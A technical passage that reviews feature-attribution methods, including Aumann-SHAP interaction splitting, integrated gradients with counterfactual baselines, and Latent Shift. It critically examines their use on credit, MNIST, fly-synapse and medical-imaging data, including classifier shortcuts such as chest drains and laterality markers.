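The same inclusion and exclusion works at every point of the grid. If debt has covered a fraction s of its change and savings a fraction t, the interaction so far is

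r(s, t) = f(s, t) − f(s, 0) − f(0, t) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between the two features is zero as long as either still has its old value, and it reaches its full size when both changes are complete. In the table, it is 0 when both changes are halfway, 0.02 when savings are complete and debt is halfway, 0.12 when debt is complete and savings are halfway, and 0.14 at the end. Half the extra savings are therefore enough to produce most of the interaction, but only if the debt reduction is complete.

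Belahcen and Mussard treat every small step as a player in a cooperative game. Here the players are two debt steps (D) and two savings steps (S). The steps join in random order, each step's credit is the change in r it causes, and a feature's credit is the sum of its steps' credits.

| Order | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| D D S S | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| D S D S | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| D S S D | 0.12 | 0.02 |
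| S D D S | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| S D S D | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| S S D D | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.103 | 0.037 |

Debt now gets almost three times as much of the interaction as savings. The credits still sum to 0.14, so completeness holds for each interaction as well as for the whole change. Economists had a similar game for sharing costs. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) analyses a version in which each unit of each good is a separate player, and a customer pays the sum of the prices of the units they consume.

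When each feature moves in a single step, the game always splits an interaction equally among its k features. The interaction stays at zero until the last of them moves, as with the lender's yes-or-no decision in the previous section, so each feature's average credit is φᵤ/k.

### Why finer grids lead to the diagonal

For the toy score x₁x₂², the credit to x₁ depends on the number of steps per feature, m. In a random order, any given step of x₁ is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2, … or m of the steps of x₂. The credit to x₁ is therefore the average of (j/m)² over j = 0, …, m, which equals 1/3 + 1/(6m). One step per feature gives 1/2, the Shapley value. Five steps give 0.367 and ten give 0.35, and the credit approaches the 1/3 that IG assigns as m grows.

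A shuffled deck of cards behaves the same way. Halfway through the deck, about half the red cards have appeared, and this fraction typically deviates less from one half in a larger deck. With two features and five steps each, the fraction of its change that a feature has covered by the midpoint has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With 100 steps each, the standard deviation is 3.5 points. With that many steps, nearly all orders stay close to the diagonal, where every feature has covered the same fraction of its change.

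Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already pointed this out for random walks on a grid. Belahcen and Mussard prove it for each interaction separately. If r has continuous slopes, the credit to feature i converges to

∫₀¹ (∂r/∂tᵢ)(τ, τ, …, τ) dτ

as the number of steps for every feature goes to infinity. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on a related limit for models that take whole functions as input. Shapley values computed on successively finer partitions of the input converge, which justifies training one explainer at several resolutions.

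A feature's own effect plus its limiting share of every interaction equals its IG credit between the two forms. For a smooth model, ordinary IG therefore gives the same totals, usually with far less computation. Aumann-SHAP also shows how each interaction is divided among its features, for instance that debt accounts for most of the joint effect of debt and savings.

### What the grid costs

Three features with five steps each make 15 players, and a direct Shapley calculation over all their combinations takes on the order of 15 × 2¹⁵, or about 490,000, operations. But the steps of one feature are interchangeable, so only the number of steps that each feature has taken matters. If p records those numbers, |p| is their sum and n is the total number of steps, the credit to feature i is

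Σ_p P(p) · (mᵢ − pᵢ)/(n − |p|) · [r(p + eᵢ) − r(p)]

Here P(p) is the share of orders that pass through p, the fraction is the chance that the next step belongs to feature i, and p + eᵢ is the grid point after that step. The computation this closed form requires grows as k(m + 1)^k with k features and m steps per feature, which is 648 in the example.

With the formula, adding steps requires little extra computation, but adding features still requires a lot. For ten features with five steps each, computing the largest interaction alone would take about 600 million operations. Belahcen and Mussard therefore recommend sampling random orders, or ignoring the larger interactions, when many features change at once.

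### Features with no halfway value

A form can't list an applicant as 40 per cent homeowner. For such a feature, *Aumann-SHAP* provides a substitute in a footnote, which is to average the predictions at the two endpoints:

f*(t) = (1 − t) · f(old value) + t · f(new value)

The model then never scores a form with an impossible category. The substitute works reasonably well when only one feature in an interaction is categorical. Let h(t) be the interaction once the category has switched and a numerical feature has covered a fraction t of its change. The category's credit on the diagonal is the average of h(t), and the numerical feature gets the rest. If the interaction appears abruptly when the numerical feature has covered 80 per cent of its change, the category gets a fifth of the interaction and the numerical feature gets four-fifths.

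When every feature in the interaction is categorical, averaging brings back the equal split. For two features, the averaged score is

(1 − s)(1 − t) f₀₀ + s(1 − t) f₁₀ + (1 − s)t f₀₁ + st f₁₁

where f₁₀, for example, is the score after only the first change. Subtracting the two separate effects leaves r(s, t) = φst. With k features it is φ · t₁t₂…tₖ. On the diagonal, the slope in every feature is φτ^(k − 1), whose integral is φ/k. The split is equal on every finite grid too, so adding steps changes nothing.

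This averaged score is the multilinear extension that the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the diagonal and the average over one-at-a-time orders agree for all pairs of endpoints only if the score is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no feature appears to a higher power than the first, and an additive part. Any difference between Aumann-SHAP and equal splitting must therefore come from the model's own predictions at intermediate values. When the interacting features are all categorical, those predictions are for forms that don't exist.

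### Why trees need more steps

A decision tree's score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. Suppose a tree adds 0.10 to the score once debt has made at least 42 per cent of its change and savings have made at least 58 per cent of theirs. On the diagonal, savings reach their threshold last, so they get the whole 0.10.

With five steps, both features pass their thresholds on the third step, so the grid can't distinguish the thresholds and each feature gets half. The share of savings is 86 per cent with seven steps, 67 per cent with ten and 77 per cent with 15. It reaches about 94 per cent with 50 steps and 99 per cent with 100. The share jumps because each grid puts the thresholds between different steps, and it rises slowly because random orders deviate from the diagonal. An ensemble with many trees has many thresholds, which should smooth out some of these jumps.

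Belahcen and Mussard suggest starting with 5 steps for linear and logistic regression, 8 for small neural networks and 10 for boosted trees. They then add steps until no feature's share changes by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.1 percentage points, for a few refinements in a row. They report that all their models met this criterion within 5 to 15 steps.

However, small changes between grids do not guarantee that the credit is close to its limit. For x₁x₂², three consecutive refinements have changed the credit by no more than the tolerance by m = 16, but the credit is still one percentage point from its limit. The convergence theorem also does not cover trees, because it requires continuous slopes.

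Ward, Kamkar and Budzik's *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* describes Generalized Integrated Gradients, which follows the diagonal through trees without a grid. The method finds the points where the diagonal crosses the trees' thresholds and credits each jump to the feature whose threshold was crossed. If the diagonal crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method uses the Shapley value to divide the jump among their features. When two yes-or-no columns both split at one half, the diagonal always crosses their thresholds together, so they share their interaction equally here as well.

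### A benchmark built on the diagonal

*Aumann-SHAP* includes a synthetic test whose "ground truth" divides an interaction 1/3 to 2/3. Equal splitting misses this division by 0.167 at any resolution, while the small-step credits converge to it. But the division is correct only if the diagonal is the right path, so the test confirms the theorem and the code but can't show that equal splitting is biased.

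Even the diagonal's credits depend on how the features are recorded. If a bank stores z = x₂² instead of x₂, the toy score x₁x₂² becomes x₁z, and the diagonal now gives each feature 1/2. The endpoints and their scores are the same, but the midpoint of the path is a different input. Ward and colleagues note that Shapley values do not change under such nonlinear rescaling, whereas the credits from a straight path do. A lender that replaced debt with its logarithm could therefore change its explanations without changing any decisions.

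There are still reasons to prefer the diagonal. For the score x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features going from 0 to 2, equal splitting gives each feature half of the change, while the diagonal gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split "unsophisticated" and consider the diagonal's much more equitable. Ward and colleagues argue that the diagonal almost always stays closer to the training data than routes that change one feature at a time, so the model's scores along it are more reliable. This argument is more persuasive for debts and salaries than for yes-or-no features, where the real data lies only at the corners.

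### German Credit

The German Credit experiments use 1,000 applicants with 27 features each. Belahcen and Mussard examine one rejected applicant in detail. They score the application with a logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted trees, and keep the lowest of the three probabilities. A search program called Growing Spheres found a counterfactual that raises this score by 0.657 through four changes. The credits with five steps per feature were:

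| Feature | Equal split | Small steps | Equal Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 | 0.301 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 | 0.131 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.158 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.067 |

Credit history drops from second place to third when small steps replace the equal split. A large part of the shift comes from the interaction between credit history and the checking account, which totals 0.132. Equal splitting gives each feature 0.066, while small steps give 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

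All four features switch between 0 and 1, so they appear to be yes-or-no indicators. Averaging the endpoint predictions for both features in this pair would have produced an equal split. The reported split is very uneven, so the models must have scored forms with a fractional value, such as 0.4, for at least one of the two.

The interaction between the checking account and loans elsewhere totals only about −0.0008, but the credits are +0.0359 and −0.0366, each more than 40 times as large. The scores for the four valid combinations of these two features show almost no interaction. The large opposing credits come from scores at values in between, which no applicant can have.

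Over a larger set of counterfactuals, the rankings from small steps and equal splitting differed in 17 of 138 cases (12 per cent). *Aumann-SHAP* treats this rate as a "faithfulness metric", but it measures how often the two rules disagree, not which of them better predicts the model's behaviour. Equal Surplus, the third rule in the table, gives each feature its own effect plus an equal share of the remainder. It ranks the four features in the same order as the small steps, although it uses no intermediate forms. One could test faithfulness by having simulated applicants make the top-ranked changes and seeing which ranking gets them accepted sooner, much as Albini and colleagues did for Counterfactual SHAP.

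The choice of rule seems to matter less for a whole portfolio than for one applicant. The three rules gave similar results when their attributions were averaged over 144 low-scoring applicants whose counterfactuals changed about 2.5 features each. Loan amount and loan duration ranked as the most important features.

### A cholesterol credit that changes sign

In the heart-disease experiment, one comparison between a patient and a counterfactual has an interaction totaling 0.0103. Equal splitting gives cholesterol a third of that total, +0.0034, while small steps give cholesterol −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard describe the small-step result as correcting a sign error that equal splitting can't detect.

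Both signs can be right because they describe different changes. The positive credit has the correct sign for resetting cholesterol alone, which would remove the whole +0.0103, since an interaction disappears whenever one of its features returns to its old value. The negative credit means that small advances in cholesterol, made while the other features advance equally, reduce the interaction on balance.

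A feature can receive a negative attribution even when resetting it would lower the output. The interaction 4st³ − 3s²t equals 1 after s and t have both gone from 0 to 1, and setting s back to 0 removes all of it. But if s and t increase together in small equal steps, s is attributed −1 and t is attributed 2. A doctor who used the −1 to predict the effect of leaving s unchanged would expect a higher output, when the output would actually be lower.

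The amounts in the heart example are also very small. The entire interaction is about 0.01 of score, and cholesterol's credit changes by less than that. A slightly different model or counterfactual could plausibly change the sign again.

### Turning a 1 into a 7

Belahcen and Mussard trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the MNIST handwritten digits, where it reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. They chose one picture of a 1 and one of a 7, and used the 109 pixels that differed noticeably in brightness as features. Ten steps per pixel gave 1,090 players, far too many for the closed form, so they sampled random orders.

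The largest positive credits fall on the top bar and upper-right hook of the 7, under both small steps and equal splitting. To compare the two rankings, Belahcen and Mussard replaced pixels of the 1 with those of the 7, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability of a 7. This is an insertion test with an actual digit as the starting image. The probability reached 0.5 after 4 pixels for small steps and after 5 for equal splitting. It took 14 pixels when they were ranked by how much their brightness changed.

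This test is useful because it compares the rankings with the model's response to actual replacements. It clearly shows that both attribution rules beat a ranking that ignores the model. The evidence that small steps beat equal splitting is much weaker, because the areas under the two curves differ by only 0.0012. That difference comes from one pair of images and sampled credits, so another seed might reverse the order. A greedy search that adds whichever pixel raises the probability most would have been a stronger baseline, and it needs no intermediate shades of grey.

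## Straight lines from an image to its generated counterfactual

Belahcen and Mussard turned a 1 into a 7 using two pictures already in the dataset. This works less well for scans and microscope images, because two pictures from different classes also differ in orientation, lighting and anatomy, and the attribution can assign some of the importance to these differences. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a generative network to redraw the original image as a member of another class, leaving the rest mostly as it was. The attribution then compares the original with the redrawn version.

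### Translating an image into another class

Their generative network is a cycle-GAN, which trains two generators together, one for each direction of translation between two classes. Each generator is trained against a network that learns to distinguish its output from real images of the target class. An image translated to the other class and back must also end up close to the original, which discourages needless changes.

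Eckstein and colleagues trained a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, without using the classifier they wanted to explain. They used the classifier only afterwards, to keep translations with a score of at least 0.8 for the new class. Images with no successful translation got no explanation. Ten classes require 45 cycle-GANs, and training the cycle-GANs for all the experiments took roughly 320 GPU-days.

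Let x_R be the real image of class i, x_C its translation into class j, and fⱼ the classifier's score for class j. The discriminative version of IG (D-IG) is the usual formula with x_R as the baseline, x_C as the input and fⱼ as the score.

An older method, input times gradient, multiplies each pixel's value by its slope. Its discriminative version multiplies the difference between the images at pixel k by the slope at the counterfactual:

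D-INGRADSₖ = | (∂fⱼ/∂xₖ)(x_C) · (x_C − x_R)ₖ |

This requires only one gradient computation but isn't complete, meaning the credits don't always add up to the change in score. On the toy score x₁x₂², going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives credits of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, although the score rises by only 1.

### Copying regions from one image into the other

The image pairs also make a new test possible. Removal tests blacken or blur pixels, but here each pixel already has a realistic replacement in the other image. The test has four steps:

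1. Pick a threshold and select all pixels with more credit than that.
2. Copy those pixels from the real image into the counterfactual, which gives a hybrid image.
3. Measure how far the classifier's score for the original class rises.
4. Repeat with other thresholds and plot the rise against the share of the image copied.

The area under this curve is the DAC score. If the original class came back all at once after a tenth of the image had been copied, the score would be about 0.9.

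Eckstein and colleagues used four datasets. Besides MNIST, they used Synapses, which contains electron microscope images from the fruit fly brain. The other two are synthetic. In Disc-A the class is whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in Disc-B it is which of three shapes is missing. The scores for one type of classifier, a VGG network, were:

| Dataset | D-IG | D-INGRADS | Difference image | IG from black | Random |
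|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

D-IG outperforms IG from a black baseline in every comparison, but the test is biased towards D-IG. IG from a black baseline can assign high attribution to pixels that are identical in the two images, and copying those pixels from one image to the other changes nothing, even if they were important to the original prediction.

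The difference image, which ranks pixels by how much the generator changed them and doesn't use the classifier, is a fairer comparison. It matches D-IG on both synthetic datasets and is slightly ahead on MNIST. Results were nearly the same with a ResNet classifier, where the difference image scored 0.83 and D-IG 0.82 on MNIST, and both scored 0.98 on Disc-B. The evidence that IG adds something beyond the generator's changes therefore comes only from Synapses, where D-IG leads by 0.12. Even there, the best score was 0.79 from DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity on the two images without using a path.

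### What the translations revealed about fly synapses

The Synapses classifier predicts which of six neurotransmitters a synapse releases, which people can't reliably do from the images. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues describe a later version in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024). It reached 87 per cent accuracy on individual synapses, and they used the DeepLift variant to find out how it told them apart. The cleft between the two neurons became brighter when the generator turned GABA synapses into acetylcholine ones, and darker when it did the reverse. Annotators who did not know the predicted classes then outlined structures in 222 real synapse images. Their outlines confirmed that the cleft is brighter in acetylcholine synapses than in GABA ones, and that glutamate synapses have larger vesicles than GABA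 ones.

These measurements show that the differences exist in real synapses. In the hybrid images, swapping a small region changed the classifier's prediction, which is evidence that the classifier uses these differences.

Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes the successor method, which uses a StarGAN, a single generator for all classes. It also copies regions in the opposite direction, from the generated image into the real one. Generators sometimes redraw parts unrelated to the class, such as a cell membrane, and the attribution mask filters out these changes.

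The lab used QuAC to study a known error, in which the classifier labels most Kenyon cell synapses as dopamine although the cells release acetylcholine. The researchers translated these synapses towards acetylcholine and annotated 100 high-scoring explanations. They had already found three of the common changes between correctly classified dopamine and acetylcholine synapses, so Kenyon cells may actually look more like the dopamine cells in the training data. One of the features, a longer cleft, can be checked independently because it should go with more receiving neurons.

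A mask can discard a change that the generator made needlessly, but it can't add one that the generator failed to make. This limitation matters more in medicine, where people may use the explanation to decide whether to trust the classifier.

### When the disease is an absence

A black baseline is supposed to represent missing information, but Geiger and colleagues point out that in a medical image, something missing can itself be a sign of disease. Manometry maps the pressure in the oesophagus while a patient swallows, and several disorders appear as low or absent pressure. A baseline of zeros has almost the same values in those areas, so IG assigns them almost no attribution. A pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, can likewise appear as a dark area on an X-ray.

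Geiger and colleagues therefore define two kinds of missingness. A baseline has "basic missingness" if the classifier's score for the disease is close to neutral. It has "semantic missingness" if it is also a plausible scan and close to the patient's own. A healthy version of the same scan meets all three conditions.

They call a baseline c a perfect counterfactual for the scan x if c has a neutral score and differs from x only in a minimal set S of pixels that cause the prediction. IG then gives no credit to pixels outside S, by the zero-credit rule, and the credits inside S sum to f(x) − f(c), by completeness.

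A generator will rarely produce a perfect counterfactual. For any other baseline b, their limit on the error is, in full:

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; c)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − c‖ + G) · ‖b − c‖

L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change with distance, and G is the steepest slope with respect to any single pixel along the paths. The bound follows because IG is the difference between scan and baseline times the average gradient along the line, and replacing the baseline c by b changes both factors. At position t, the two lines are (1 − t)‖b − c‖ apart, so the average gradients differ by at most ½L‖b − c‖, which gives the first term. The second term is the change in the difference between scan and baseline, multiplied by a slope of at most G.

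The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network the gradient is discontinuous, so there is generally no finite L. A closer baseline can also do worse, because a small difference in one sensitive pixel produces an error, while differences in pixels that the classifier ignores don't change the attribution.

Geiger and colleagues added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The original scans served as exact counterfactuals. The attributions gradually overlapped less with the tumour as the researchers moved the baseline from the exact counterfactual, through generated ones, to a black image.

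### Results on three kinds of scan

Two methods generated the counterfactuals for real scans. One uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a scan into a short code and reconstructs it. The method adjusts the patient's code until the classifier's confidence that the reconstruction is healthy reaches 99 per cent, or until it has made 50 adjustments. The other uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering the result towards the healthy class. The diffusion method doesn't use the classifier.

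The evaluation used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with pneumothorax and 277 brain scans with tumours, all with the diseased area marked. The main measure was the share of attribution that fell outside the marked area, in per cent:

| Method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| IG from a blurred scan | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| IG averaged over 50 training scans | 83 | 92 | 75 |
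| IG averaged over 50 healthy scans | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| IG from VAE counterfactual | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| IG from diffusion counterfactual | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| VAE difference image | 87 | 97 | 89 |
| Diffusion difference image | 91 | 97 | 90 |

The counterfactual baselines did best overall, though on chest X-rays the blurred scan was about as good. Healthy scans from other people were much less useful than a healthy version of the patient's own scan, which supports generating one. But most of the attribution still fell outside the marked area, where a perfect counterfactual that changed only the disease would have left none.

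The plain difference images did much worse than IG with the same counterfactuals. On brain scans, IG lowered the share outside the tumour from about 90 per cent to 60. The difference image treats every change in brightness alike, while IG gives less credit to changes that barely affect the score. The one exception was in manometry, where the VAE difference image was marginally better than IG at ranking diseased pixels above the rest (0.33 against 0.32). These results are stronger evidence for IG than those from 2021 because the advantage appears in all three datasets.

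### Localisation that comes from the generator

The proposition about perfect counterfactuals holds for every classifier, including one with random weights. If a generator changed only the tumour, IG would highlight only the tumour, even for a classifier that had learned nothing about tumours.

The generators concentrate their changes on the disease. Pixels inside the marked area changed on average 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as those outside. The diffusion method reinforces this with a soft mask that moves weakly changed pixels back towards the original scan. Some of the good localisation must therefore come from the generator, although the poor difference images suggest that the classifier's gradients also contribute. Randomising the classifier's weights and recomputing IG on the same pairs of scans could separate the two, because any localisation that remained could not come from what the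 classifier had learned.

Ablation tests, a form of deletion test, could in principle show whether the classifier relies on the highlighted areas. Geiger and colleagues ran them with three replacement values: the scan's mean brightness, the midpoint of its range and the average healthy scan. The results varied with the choice. They also made a reference map by keeping only the part of the black-baseline attribution inside the marked area. If the classifier relied mainly on the disease, removing this map's top pixels should have lowered the score quickly, but often it didn't.

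They give two possible reasons. The altered scans may be off-distribution, or the classifier may use information outside the marked area. Because the tests can't tell these apart, they reject ablation as a measure of medically meaningful attribution and rely on overlap with the marked area instead. Overlap is a reasonable measure of whether a map makes medical sense, but it can't replace a test of faithfulness. If the classifier does use information elsewhere in the scan, a faithful map must assign credit there, which lowers its overlap.

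The generator also affects stability. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that when a generative model helps produce the counterfactual, the explanation depends on that model as well as the classifier. In its example, three methods turn the same handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier labels all three results as 7 with high confidence, but they look different, and one is almost indistinguishable from the 9. IG computed with each of them would divide a similar change in score among different pixels.

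Averaging is one response to this problem. Geiger and colleagues averaged IG over 50 counterfactuals per scan, which changed the share outside the marked area by at most two percentage points. But two maps can have the same share outside it and still highlight different pixels, so this small change is weak evidence that a single patient's map is stable.

### A marker that the counterfactual leaves in place

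Medical classifiers often rely on features other than the disease. Like many published COVID-19 detectors, the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) were trained on X-rays whose positive and negative cases came from different sources. They lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. One cause was the laterality marker, a letter on the film indicating left or right, which differed in style between sources. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

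Suppose a classifier relies on such a marker, and the generator heals the lungs but leaves the marker alone. The marker then gets zero credit. Whether anyone notices depends on how the classifier combines the two features. Let m be 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not, and let d be 1 for diseased lungs and 0 for healthy ones. In these two invented classifiers, the original scan has both and scores 0.9:

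| Score | Lungs healed, marker kept | IG credit to lungs | IG credit to marker | Disease kept, marker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6m + 0.3d | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9md | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With the first classifier, the counterfactual still scores 0.6, so it isn't neutral, and anyone who checks the score will see that something is missing. With the second, the counterfactual scores zero and passes this check, but all the attribution goes to the lungs. Nothing in it shows that removing the marker alone would also have brought the score to zero.

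This is a realistic concern for the chest X-rays in the table. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so drains are common in the positive cases. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a classifier whose AUROC, which measures how well it separates the two classes, was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studies the same shortcut on SIIM-ACR, the dataset from which Geiger and colleagues took their X-rays. Their marked areas cover the pneumothorax, so an attribution that correctly exposed a reliance on drains would have scored worse.

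Geiger and colleagues' chest counterfactuals were also the least convincing. They measured the distance between groups of scans using the classifier's internal features. Diseased scans were 414 from healthy ones, while two sets of healthy scans were 21 apart. The diffusion counterfactuals were still 348 from the healthy scans, and the VAE ones 388. They attribute the remaining gap to imperfect generators, small samples and anatomy carried over from the patient. Drains carried over from the original scan could also widen it.

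Generated counterfactuals can also expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues trained GANs to translate between positive and negative X-rays, and the networks frequently added or removed laterality markers. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) shows a counterfactual that revealed that a classifier relied on medical devices to diagnose fluid around the lungs. In both cases the generator changed the suspicious feature, as a generator probably will if it learns every difference between the two groups. A counterfactual can reveal less about shortcuts the closer it comes to the medical ideal of changing only the disease, because it then leaves such features unchanged.

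Guiding the generator with the classifier helps only partly. The VAE method has to keep changing the scan while the score stays high, which might eventually remove the marker, but it could also lower the score through some other change. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) observes that most methods of this kind are limited to realistic images but do not prevent realistic changes that are irrelevant.

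The most direct check is to edit the marker itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but someone has to suspect the marker first. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained a bone-age classifier to associate a tag on the scan with one class, then compared attributions for the same scans with and without the tag. Hospital staff who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to make that comparison.

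### Half-blended images

Even with a good counterfactual, IG takes its gradients at blends of the two images. Geiger and colleagues argue that these blends are more likely to be realistic when the baseline is a healthy version of the same scan, because the line is shorter and the anatomy matches. This is plausible for a tumour that appears as a bright patch, since a half-blend looks like a fainter tumour, but less plausible when a structure moves. If the edge of a lung is in a different place in the counterfactual, the half-blend contains two faint edges.

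The synthetic Disc-A images show the problem most clearly. To change an odd number of triangles into an even one, the generator can add a triangle, which is half transparent at the midpoint of the line. The training images contain only opaque triangles, so the midpoint image has no correct class, and the classifier's gradient there depends on how it happens to treat faint shapes. IG still includes that gradient in the credits. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the credits still sum to the right total.

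The region-swapping test avoids transparent shapes, but its hybrids can have visible seams, which Eckstein and colleagues reduce by smoothing the edges of the copied region. A large change in score after a swap is therefore better evidence than a large credit from IG, though the seam could still cause part of the change.

A different path could avoid some of the blends. Sarpong and Commey describe Guided IG, which chooses its path using the classifier's gradients instead of following a straight line. In the comparison by Geiger and colleagues, Guided IG left the same shares outside the marked area as ordinary IG from black (85, 92 and 65 per cent). Changing the baseline had a much larger effect. Generative models can also supply curved paths of more realistic images, but Kavak and Wachinger found that straightening such paths did not make the attributions worse.

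## Frames produced by moving through a generative model

Half-blended scans have faint double edges because moving in a straight line between two images mixes them pixel by pixel. One can instead change the image's short code, called the latent code, in small steps and have a generative model, such as the VAE in the previous section, draw an image at each step. In these frames, an enlarged heart can shrink instead of fading into a smaller one.

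### Latent Shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used this idea to explain chest X-ray classifiers. Their method, Latent Shift, needs a classifier f and an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E and a decoder D trained to reproduce X-rays. It has four steps:

1. Encode the X-ray x to get its code, z = E(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code, g = ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
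3. Decode the frames D(z + λg) for several positive and negative step sizes λ.
4. Play the frames as a short animation.

A search sets the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30 per cent at one end and rises by 5 per cent at the other. Changing the pixels directly along the gradient would usually produce an adversarial example, in which changes too small to see flip the prediction. A short latent code restricts such changes. With long codes, the changes were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease, while with very short ones, the ribs disappeared from the images. The researchers settled on a code of 4,608 numbers.

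Latent Shift reduces the frames to a heatmap by taking each pixel's largest absolute difference from the frame at λ = 0. The heatmap measures how much each pixel changed, like the difference images in the previous section, and doesn't satisfy completeness. The frames could also serve as the path for a path attribution.

Even then, the credits would sum to a score change that starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction, not from the X-ray. Reconstruction alone lowered the prediction by 0.12 on average for X-rays with the disease and by 0.04 for those without. For one classifier of effusion (fluid around the lungs), the average prediction fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The frames can't show what caused this drop because it happens before the first frame.

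The researchers compared the heatmaps with areas that experts had marked. They selected as many top pixels as the marked area contained and divided the overlap by the combined area. The results for one classifier, averaged over 80 images per finding, were:

| Finding | Classifier's AUC | Plain gradient | IG from an all-zero image | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
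| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Across all three classifiers, Latent Shift beat IG in 12 of 14 comparisons but beat the plain gradient in only 7. Overlap may also be a poor guide to animation quality, since longer codes gave more overlap but worse-looking frames.

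A randomisation test was more favourable to Latent Shift. The researchers reset the classifier's layers one after another, starting at the output, and the Latent Shift heatmap lost its resemblance to the original faster than the other methods' heatmaps did. The heatmap therefore depends on what the classifier has learned and not only on the autoencoder.

### The study with radiologists

Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions twice on a five-point scale, once with three conventional heatmaps and once with the Latent Shift heatmap beside the animation. Half of the predictions were wrong according to the labels. With Latent Shift, confidence was 0.15 points higher for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for wrong ones (p = 0.57), though the latter difference is compatible with no effect.

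There is no good evidence that the animation made the radiologists trust wrong predictions more. But the study was meant to test whether it helped them catch errors, and if it had, their confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen. The two changes differ by 0.11 points, which is only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat all the ratings as independent. The radiologists also saw the animation and the new heatmap together, so the study can't separate their effects.

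Their comments are more informative. Both preferred Latent Shift, and one noticed that the changes were often at the edge of an abnormality or even in the opposite lung. The other was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube. This fits the tiny overlap for pneumothorax in the table and is the same chest-drain shortcut described in the previous section. It is still a suspicion, which could be tested by removing the tube from the images and running the classifier again.

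### Small steps and a penalty on distance

Latent Shift computes the gradient g once and then moves along it in a straight line through the latent space. The score initially rises at a rate of ‖g‖² per unit of λ, so a small enough step always has the intended effect. Further along, the rate is the dot product g(λ) · g, where g(λ) is the gradient at the new code, so the score moves the wrong way once the gradient has turned by more than 90 degrees.

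In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) show this failure in two brain scans with stroke lesions. The classifier's probability of a lesion began close to 1, and larger and larger single steps lowered it no further than 0.51 and 0.46. They also object that Latent Shift does not limit how far the code moves, so the result may no longer resemble the patient's scan.

Their alternative recomputes the gradient after every small step and minimises

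−log p(z) + α‖z − E(x)‖₁

where p(z) is the probability of the wanted class for the decoded image and α was 100. The second term penalises distance from the original code. After 20 steps the probability of a lesion was below 0.2 in both scans, and it went on to converge to 0. Small steps alone were not enough. Without the penalty, in the one scan they tested this on, some step sizes never reached a low probability. Others did so only briefly, and the images bore little resemblance to the original.

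The improvement in localisation was smaller. The brightest pixel of the new heatmap was in the correct brain region, out of six, in 65 per cent of scans, compared with 61 per cent for the plain gradient, 58 for Latent Shift and 38 for IG. On lung scans, the overlap score was 0.520 for the new method and 0.512 for Latent Shift. Every method scored close to 0.5, probably because the measure averages the overlap for the lesion with the overlap for the background, which is nearly always close to complete. If so, even the best method's heatmaps overlapped the lesions by only about 4 per cent.

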